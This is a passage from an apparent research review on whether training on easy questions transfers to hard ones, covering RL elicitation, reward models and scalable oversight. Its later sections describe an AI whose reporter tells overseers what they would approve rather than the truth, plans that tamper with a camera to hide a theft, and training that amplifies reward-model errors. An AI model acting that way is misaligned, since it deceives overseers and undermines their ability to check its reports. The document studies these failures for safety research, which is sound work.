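The explanation is that the success rates of the individual steps multiply. If a model performs each step correctly 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes five in a row 0.24% of the time. If practice raises the rate for each step to 70%, it completes all five 17% of the time. Slightly more than doubling the success rate on each step therefore makes success on the whole chain 69 times as likely. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the models each step separately, along with the correct result of the previous step, and multiplied the success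 rates. The products predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

By their definition, this counts as a new capability, because the model went from almost never solving a problem to solving it reliably. But the untrained model in the example would have a 27% chance of completing the chain at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether training created the ability or elicited it depends on how many attempts the researcher allows, so part of the dispute is about the definition. For transfer, it matters more that the model could already perform every step.

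Format might account for some of the jump, because the marking program required an exact match in a final box and a model that ignored the box would have scored zero. Training a comparison group on the answer format alone would show how much. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some steps they had performed well before, while the Qwen models mostly remained good at the steps they could already do.

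Wang and colleagues suggest that such losses also explain why untrained models can outperform trained ones at large k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one can solve only the first.

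### When the training topic hardly matters

If practising mathematics teaches a model mathematics, it should help on mathematics tests much more than practising something else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same algorithm for every copy but varied where the prompts came from and how they rewarded the replies. One copy practised competition problems, and a program checked its answers. Another practised general conversation, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies without seeing a reference answer.

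| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% |
| Mathematics, preference scores | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% |
| Conversation, preference scores | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% |

Training on conversation raised the MATH-500 score by 93% as much as training on mathematics did. The mathematics-trained model also improved by 24 points on programming, although its training set contained almost no programming problems. General conversation is unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the model probably had most of the necessary ability already and needed some general training to use it. Random rewards also raised an earlier Qwen model's mathematics scores, which suggests that this model family may improve unusually easily with training.

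Better formatting explains little of the MATH-500 gain. Yin and colleagues found that 1.8% of the untrained model's replies had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, compared with 0.6% of the mathematics-trained model's. Formatting therefore accounts for about 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained, and fewer reasoning errors account for the other seven. Their error analysis doesn't cover programming, where formatting could matter more.

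The results are less one-sided on AIME, where conversation practice produced only 61% of the gain from checked mathematics problems. The difference is 2.6 points on 90 problems, so it could be chance, but it may mean that the hardest problems benefit from something only mathematics practice provides. Three kinds of training also beat the untrained model on AIME at every k up to 32. That doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up.

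Yin and colleagues varied the subject rather than the difficulty, so their results bear on difficulty tiers only indirectly. But if a gain barely depends on whether the model was trained on mathematics or conversation, it probably depends little on whether the mathematics was easy or hard, and a high SGR would not be surprising.

### How few examples are enough

Eliciting a skill should take fewer examples than teaching one, so a researcher can train separate copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 easy questions and test them all on the hard tier. Suppose the format-only score is 42%. If the copies score 50%, 52% and 52%, ten examples produced most of the gain and elicitation is likely. If they score 42%, 45% and 52%, the model was probably learning something during training.

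Published results on this test also lean toward elicitation. Hase and colleagues got much of the transfer they measured with ten examples in a prompt. Yin and colleagues got most of their gains in mathematics and programming from 1,000 prompts, though conversation kept improving with more. Wen and colleagues found that sound reasoning on AIME 2024 increased within the first 20 training steps. Each step involved 16 updates, so this is better evidence that the improvement was fast than that it needed few examples.

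The test is only suggestive, because models can learn a simple new rule from a handful of examples and may need many to reliably use a skill they already have. The result also depends heavily on which ten examples are chosen, so each small training set needs several random draws. Training every copy for the same number of updates would separate the effect of more questions from that of longer training, but the copy trained on the smallest set would then see the same questions so often that it might memorize them.

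### Tasks that pretraining did not contain

When researchers test a model on ordinary school or competition questions, they can't be sure what it learned in pretraining. Invented tasks let them control this. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where 10 + 1 = 0. Each problem replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols in a new order, so the model couldn't recall an answer. In half of the problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number. In the other half, it saw the result and had to find the starting number.

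A problem of either kind has a forward solution, which follows the operations in order, and a backward solution, which undoes them from the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on problems with two to five steps, using only forward solutions for some copies, only backward solutions for others, and a random mixture for the rest. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on either the same short problems or problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

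| Solutions shown in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Training on short problems helped only the model that had already learned both methods. Its SGR is 13/48.7, or 27%. Before reinforcement learning, it chose between the methods at random. After training on short problems, it worked forward when the problem gave the starting number, and its accuracy on long problems that gave this number rose from 64% to 92%. On long problems that gave only the result, accuracy rose from 27% to 32%, compared with 94% after training on long problems. The model's improved choice of method carried over from short to long problems, but its ability to work backward over many steps barely improved.

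That failure doesn't show that short and long problems require different skills. The backward-only model already solved nearly 100% of the short problems that suited its method, so practice on them would have provided almost no learning signal. Short problems that it still failed half the time would have been a fairer test.

The two kinds of improvement also happened at different speeds. When the model with both methods was trained on long problems, it learned to choose between the methods in about 40 steps, while its execution kept improving well after that. If a learning curve rises quickly and then slowly, training may therefore be eliciting an ability the model already had while gradually improving another.

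In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues joined short problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts if fine-tuning had included two-part chains. If fine-tuning had included only the separate problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains didn't help, even though the model could solve the parts. The model may have solved too few chains to earn any rewards, as happened with the star-shaped graphs.

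Other studies disagree about whether models can combine skills without having seen combinations. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes Yuan's task, in which 24 invented functions transform strings of text, and difficulty is the number of functions applied in a row. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also found transfer to larger problems and to new arrangements of steps in a number puzzle. Transfer was weaker for some arrangements than for others with the same number of levels, so the number of steps didn't account for all of the difficulty.

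In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training but failed on most problems that needed both. If these problems only required using one skill after the other, a model that scored 69% on each should solve about 48% of them. The models therefore lacked something else, such as the ability to recognize how the skills fit together.

Training on some short combinations of skills seems to help models with longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding pairs of linked problems to the training data raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was not always enough for the combined tasks. We expect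 this asymmetry wherever hard questions include the steps needed for easy ones.

Most of these tasks prevent the model from recalling answers, but they don't rule out every skill it already had. A model that has never seen the coded travel instructions has still seen base 7 and addition. To test more strictly whether training taught the skill, a researcher could give invented functions meaningless names and hide their rules, then confirm that the untrained model scores no better than chance on one-step problems, even after many attempts. If training on one-step problems then improved performance on chains of five functions, the model must have learned the functions in training, although it might already have known how to follow steps in order.

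### How far an elicited skill reaches

An elicited skill can carry over only as far as the model's existing ability on the hard tier. Pass@k on whole hard questions can underestimate that ability, because a model may be able to do each step but almost never complete the whole chain, so it also helps to test the steps separately.

| What the untrained model can do on hard questions | Likely effect of easy training |
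|---|---|
| Find a sound solution in some attempts | Accuracy rises toward the share of questions it can solve this way |
| Perform every step, but rarely complete the chain | Accuracy can rise sharply, even from near zero, if the easy questions practise those steps |
| Perform some steps but not others, or fail to combine them | Accuracy stays low, however high the easy scores become |

For example, suppose the extra step in the simplified model with an easy step and an extra step succeeds only 5% of the time. Accuracy on hard problems could then be no higher than 5%, even if easy training made the easy step perfect.

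## Supervising answers that humans cannot check

If the hard questions in the invented case had no answer key, a researcher could still train the model on the 1,000 easy questions but could not tell whether accuracy on the hard ones had risen from 40% to 52%. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people struggle to judge its answers. One approach is to strengthen the overseer, for example by having two copies of the model argue against each other in front of a human judge. Another is to make the model generalize well from the labels people can provide, as easy-to-hard training tries to do. Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, reserves the term "scalable oversight" for strengthening the overseer, but argues that researchers should mix the two approaches freely.

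How much easy-to-hard training can help depends on why it raises scores. If it elicits a skill the model already has, correct labels on easy questions may be all the supervision the model needs. If it teaches a skill or a format, those labels help less with hard questions. If it teaches a shortcut that works only on easy questions, a model that scores 91% on them could get almost any score on hard ones, even one below the untrained model's 40%. A supervisor without labels for hard questions could not tell these four cases apart, because the model would score 91% on easy questions in each.

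### When easy labels beat hard ones

Many hard questions can be checked, but at a high cost, so a supervisor with a fixed budget can buy a few hard labels or a larger number of easy ones. Hase and colleagues used probes to compare these options at equal total cost, with each hard label costing twice as much as an easy one. The easy labels usually gave better results on hard questions.

The two-to-one price ratio is a rough guess. Hase and colleagues note that it is close to the ratio of high-school to college questions in their MMLU selection, 1,143 to 603, but a benchmark's mix of questions is weak evidence about labelling costs. If experts in a narrow field charge ten times as much as other labellers, the case for easy labels is stronger.

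In the simulation of labelling errors, training on easy labels also gave better results than training on hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Hase and colleagues consider such rates plausible because experts are estimated to score about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A rough calculation for the invented case gives a similar break-even point. Suppose the gain from training shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong labels, and that share is p for easy labels and 2p for hard ones. Easy training then gains 12(1 − p) points and hard training gains 14(1 − 2p), so they break even when p is 12.5%. If clean easy labels gained only 7 points, for an SGR of 50%, p would have to reach 33%, and two thirds of the hard labels would be wrong. Easy labels are therefore worth using instead of hard ones mainly when transfer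 is already good, and a supervisor has to establish that first.

When nobody can label the hard questions, training on them isn't an option, so SGR is no longer the relevant measure. The supervisor instead needs to know whether training on easy questions beats no training. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions nobody can label, such as unsolved scientific problems, because they could only test on questions that people had already labelled reliably.

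### Reward models trained on easy problems

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so the ability to check might carry over to harder problems more readily than the ability to solve. Sun and colleagues tested this with reward models, which score solutions instead of writing them. They trained these models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each line is right. Sun and colleagues also trained a version on both kinds of data, which worked best when people provided the line-by-line labels.

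Process reward models could transfer between difficulty levels because they score individual steps. A line of algebra in a level 5 solution may look much like one in a level 2 solution, even if the model checking it would never have generated it.

Sun and colleagues first used the scores for re-ranking, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model helps select an answer. Their preferred method, weighted voting, adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15, by 1.3 to 0.5.

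Re-ranking 1,024 solutions per problem raised a 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 52.5% on the 500 test problems. Models of that size trained on easy problems reached 46.0% or 43.4% with majority voting over 256 solutions, depending on the solutions used for training. The comparison isn't exact because the number of solutions differs, but Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting at equal numbers, with a larger advantage on hard problems.

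Their programming results allow a closer check because they include pass@16, the highest score that any method of choosing among 16 programs could reach. The table covers the larger Code Llama model, which, like its reward model, was trained only on introductory problems.

| Tier | Test problems | Solved with one program | Solved with the reward model's choice of 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
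|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 19 | 30 | 44 |
| Interview | 300 | 16 | 32 | 55 |
| Competition | 100 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

On introductory problems, the reward model gained 11 of the 25 problems that better selection could add, or 44%. On the harder interview problems, it gained 16 of 39, or 41%. For the smaller Code Llama, the share was higher on interview problems (43%) than on introductory ones (29%). The ability to recognize a correct program seems to carry over to problems one tier harder with little or no loss. The competition tier has too few solved problems to show whether it carries over to problems two tiers harder.

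### Breaking down the 34.0%

Sun and colleagues also used reward models in reinforcement learning, which lets a model train on hard problems that have no supplied answers. A 7-billion-parameter model with human supervision only on levels 1 to 3 reached 34.0% on the same 500 problems. The previous best result, from a model with supervision at all levels, was 33.0%.

The table breaks the result down by difficulty for models that started from easy MetaMath solutions. The DPO algorithm trains a model to prefer the better of two solutions. The two runs on all problems used known answers only for the easy ones.

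| Training after fine-tuning | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 (44.1%) | 39 (14.9%) | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, known answers only | 121 (50.8%) | 40 (15.3%) | 32.2% |
| DPO on easy problems, with reward model | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems, with reward model | 118 (49.6%) | 28 (10.7%) | 29.2% |
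| PPO on all problems, with reward model | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 34.0% |

Of the 26 additional problems behind the 34.0%, 23 were easy and three were hard. A gain of three problems out of 262 could easily be chance. DPO reached the same scores with easy problems alone, so training on hard problems wasn't necessary. When DPO training also included hard problems, the model solved 11 fewer hard problems than before.

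The results were slightly better with the PRM800K solutions. PPO with a reward model raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39, but PPO on easy problems with known answers had already reached 37. Sun and colleagues also used accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide when to stop training, which a real supervisor couldn't do without labels for the hard problems.

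The re-ranking results are therefore much better evidence of easy-to-hard transfer than the 34.0%. Both can be right, partly because re-ranking used up to 1,024 attempts per problem while the reinforcement learning scores come from one. A reward model's errors also do more harm in reinforcement learning. If one wrong solution in a hundred gets a high score, it will rarely change the result of a weighted vote, but training will make such solutions more common. Sun and colleagues suspect a mild form of this problem even in re-ranking, where choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than weighted voting. On questions without an answer key, the reward would keep rising and nobody would know that accuracy had fallen.

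Step-by-step scoring also requires steps that somebody can check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous systems, finds that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work often lacks labels for individual steps.

### True answers and approved answers

Even when easy and hard questions clearly share a skill, a model trained on easy labels could learn to give the answer a person would approve rather than the true answer. The two are the same on questions that people can answer reliably, so the labels would be the same either way.

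*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the system must have information about the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses the system's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot label.

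Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the system's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Write t(x) for the true answer in scene x and h(x) for the answer a person would give. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(h(x) | x) over scenes in which h(x) = t(x), so both reporters can achieve the same loss. More scenes of the same kind won't make training favor one over the other. But if a plan hides a theft by tampering with the camera in a way a person can't detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

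Label errors favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 simple scenes, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while an honest reporter matches 980. If the labels are perfect, both can match all 1,000.

Testing for a shared skill can't show whether a model answers truthfully or predicts what people will say, because predicting what people will say is itself a skill that works at every difficulty level. If the same people wrote the answer keys for the easy and hard questions, a model that simulates them would show perfect transfer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument that when AI systems do safety research, training them on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones reviewers miss.

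Christiano and colleagues think that training on easy questions could plausibly produce the direct translator, because the system has already worked out what is happening and translating that information may be the most natural way to answer. They reject the method because they want one that works even in the worst case, and they can describe a case where it fails. Their argument shows that easy labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but not how often training would go wrong in practice. The experiments with quirky models are mildly encouraging, since probes trained on easy questions recovered much of the truth on hard ones even when the prompt called for a wrong answer.

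Better labels can rule out some simulators. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get this scene wrong, because the tampering would fool that observer. A reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, would get it right but could still miss a trick that no person would think of.

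### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks make easy-to-hard training look more reliable than it would be on questions people can't check. They built datasets with three problems that may arise with real questions: features that stand out more than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions without a definite answer. They also tested unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw correct answers from a model without correct labels.

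Every method had to judge whether a statement was true without writing reasoning. The models were pretrained-only versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Several methods compare a model's activations when "yes" follows a statement with its activations when "no" follows.

| Method | Correct labels used | How it judges a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
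| Prompt with random labels | None | Does the same after examples with random answers |
| Bootstrapped prompt | None | Does the same after examples that the model labelled itself, over several rounds |
| Random probe | None | Uses a random direction in the activations |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | None | Finds a direction that gives "yes" and "no" confident, opposite scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Uses the direction in which the yes-no differences vary most |
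| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS with easy labels | Easy | Fits the CCS objective and the easy labels together |
| Ensembles | None or easy | Combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighted by agreement or by performance on easy data |

For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also gave a prompt and a probe correct labels from the hard data.

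The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a different verb tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion does more damage because it is more salient to the model.

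Naturally occurring features caused similar problems. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, every method except the bootstrapped prompt gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as closely as their sexual explicitness, or more closely.

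In this small-scale test, the character's opinion stands in for an approved answer. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparisons of numbers, which involve no characters, so its labels did not train it to ignore opinions. A supervisor who knows about a misleading feature can add it to easy questions at random so that it doesn't predict the label, but this won't help with features nobody has thought of.

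The second test concerns unbalanced training sets. Someone building a detector for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples, and can't balance them without knowing which are which. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no other method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, but the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the larger model. The probe doesn't train on the commands, so their balance can't affect it.

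This is the study's best result for easy labels, and the probe behind it had only learned which of two numbers is larger. But with the smaller model, the probe's AUROC was 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. Its lead over the unsupervised methods may also come partly from their weaknesses. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute these methods' poor results even on balanced commands to features such as answer length.

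An unbalanced training set doesn't always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but they did as well as before or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and opinions something in between. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but for every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores. If the scores for mathematics and politics have the same average, the mathematics scores were at most about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. The methods were therefore almost as confident about opinions as about mathematics. The bootstrapped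 prompt classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, or combining many probes, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three tests. These failures may not occur with every kind of easy training. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, their main easy set contained only number comparisons, and a model that writes out its reasoning might ignore a character's opinion more easily. They acknowledge that some of their data, such as the mixture of arithmetic and politics, isn't very realistic. Still, they could detect the failures only because they had the correct answers.

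### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Easy-to-hard training avoids unreliable labels by using only questions that people can answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues instead studied how much a strong model could learn from unreliable labels. The labels came from a weaker model, which stood in for the human supervisor. In one case, according to Ansh, the weaker model was comparable to GPT-2 and the strong model to GPT-4.

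The usual score for these experiments measures improvement from the weak supervisor's accuracy, whereas SGR measures it from the untrained strong model's. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 20% on hard questions and the strong model scores 40% untrained, 45% after training on the supervisor's labels and 54% after training on correct ones. By the usual score, the strong model has closed (45 − 20)/(54 − 20), or 74%, of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. By SGR, it has gained 5 of a possible 14 points, or 36%. Hase and colleagues prefer the untrained baseline because an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one.

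The risk in weak-to-strong training is that the student copies the supervisor's mistakes, as a human simulator would. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly theoretical study, concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. Calibration also connects the two approaches, because a well-calibrated supervisor can identify doubtful labels and discard them, leaving an easy training set.

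### A procedure for supervisors

A supervisor with labels for easy problems but not hard ones can still run most of the tests for a shared skill on the tiers that people can check. On the hard tier, the supervisor can run some weaker versions of these tests.

| Test | On checkable tiers | On hard questions without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer matrix | Full matrix, including training and testing on the same tier | Not possible |
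| Format-only arm | Full comparison of scores | Count the replies that are complete and readable |
| Cross-tier probe | Accuracy on new questions, with the usual controls | Check whether the probe agrees with the model's answers |
| Mixed-difficulty ablation | Full comparison | Only with a reward model in place of labels |
| Repeated attempts | Pass@k | Measure how often the attempts agree with one another |
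| Separate steps | Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on any steps that people can check |

Agreement in the right-hand column is weak evidence, because a shared mistake produces it too. The supervisor should therefore treat the hardest checkable tier as if nobody could check it, by training and choosing all the settings on easier tiers alone and looking at that tier's labels only once, at the end. Unlike Sun and colleagues' stopping rule, this procedure uses only information that would be available for questions that humans cannot check.

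Accuracy usually declines as questions get harder, even when the skill carries over perfectly. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, will solve 81% of two-step problems, 66% of four-step problems and 43% of eight-step problems. The supervisor can estimate per-step accuracy from the shortest problems, use it to predict scores on longer problems that can still be checked, and compare those predictions with the actual scores. If the model solves about 43% of eight-step problems, a forecast of 19% for uncheckable 16-step problems is reasonable. If it solves only 25%, longer problems require something beyond accuracy on single steps, and the forecast has no basis.

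When questions have no countable steps, SGR on each tier that humans can check is more useful than raw accuracy. Values of 95%, 93% and 94% on successively harder tiers would support using the model one tier further. Values of 95%, 75% and 50% would suggest that easy labels are becoming less useful, and a score below the untrained model's would be a reason to stop. Each value needs an uncertainty interval, since noise in small tiers can easily produce or hide such a trend.

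Even a flat trend can't show what happens when people become unable to check answers, because that is where the true answers and the ones people approve begin to differ. To test this, the supervisor can use questions that experts can answer but non-experts often get wrong. Non-experts label the easy questions for training, then label the harder ones so that experts can find their mistakes. For example, there might be 200 harder questions on which most non-experts choose the same wrong answer. If training on the easy questions makes the model give that wrong answer on 45% of them, up from 30%, it is teaching the model to imitate the labellers. If the share of true answers rises instead, that is evidence against imitation, at least for mistakes of this kind.

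Answers to some hard questions can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such checks, including running a program and submitting a proof to a formal checker. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, however hard the proof was to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Good checks of this kind are usually unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and complex, multi-step tasks carried out by AI systems.

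Partial labels can help too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that no single expert can fully answer, but for which an expert can rule out an option in their own field. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, with each equally likely. A wrong answer from the model will then match the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the model chooses the ruled-out option on 16% of questions, it is wrong on about 48% and right on about 52%, even though nobody knows which answers are right. This estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points instead of 4. The estimate will also be biased if experts mostly rule out the obviously wrong options.

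Other questions are answered later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research that scientists completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The supervisor then knows the answers, but the model can't have memorized them. If training changes whether the model is correct on 20 out of 100 such questions, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 9 points. A test of this size could detect the 12-point gain in the invented case, but not a gain half that size. Questions that scientists resolve soon are probably easier than those that stay open, so the test may overestimate how well the model does on the open ones.

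Some judgements can be neither proved nor checked against a later outcome, such as how much evidence a body of experiments provides about a future system's safety. For these, the supervisor needs a comparable field with more reliable answers. Ansh suggests one that is just as difficult but easier to check, such as designing secure cryptography. Training on hard cryptography problems with reliable labels would require transfer between subjects rather than between difficulty levels. Ansh expects this to be easier, based on intuition rather than experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is still no way to directly measure transfer to a task whose results nobody can evaluate.
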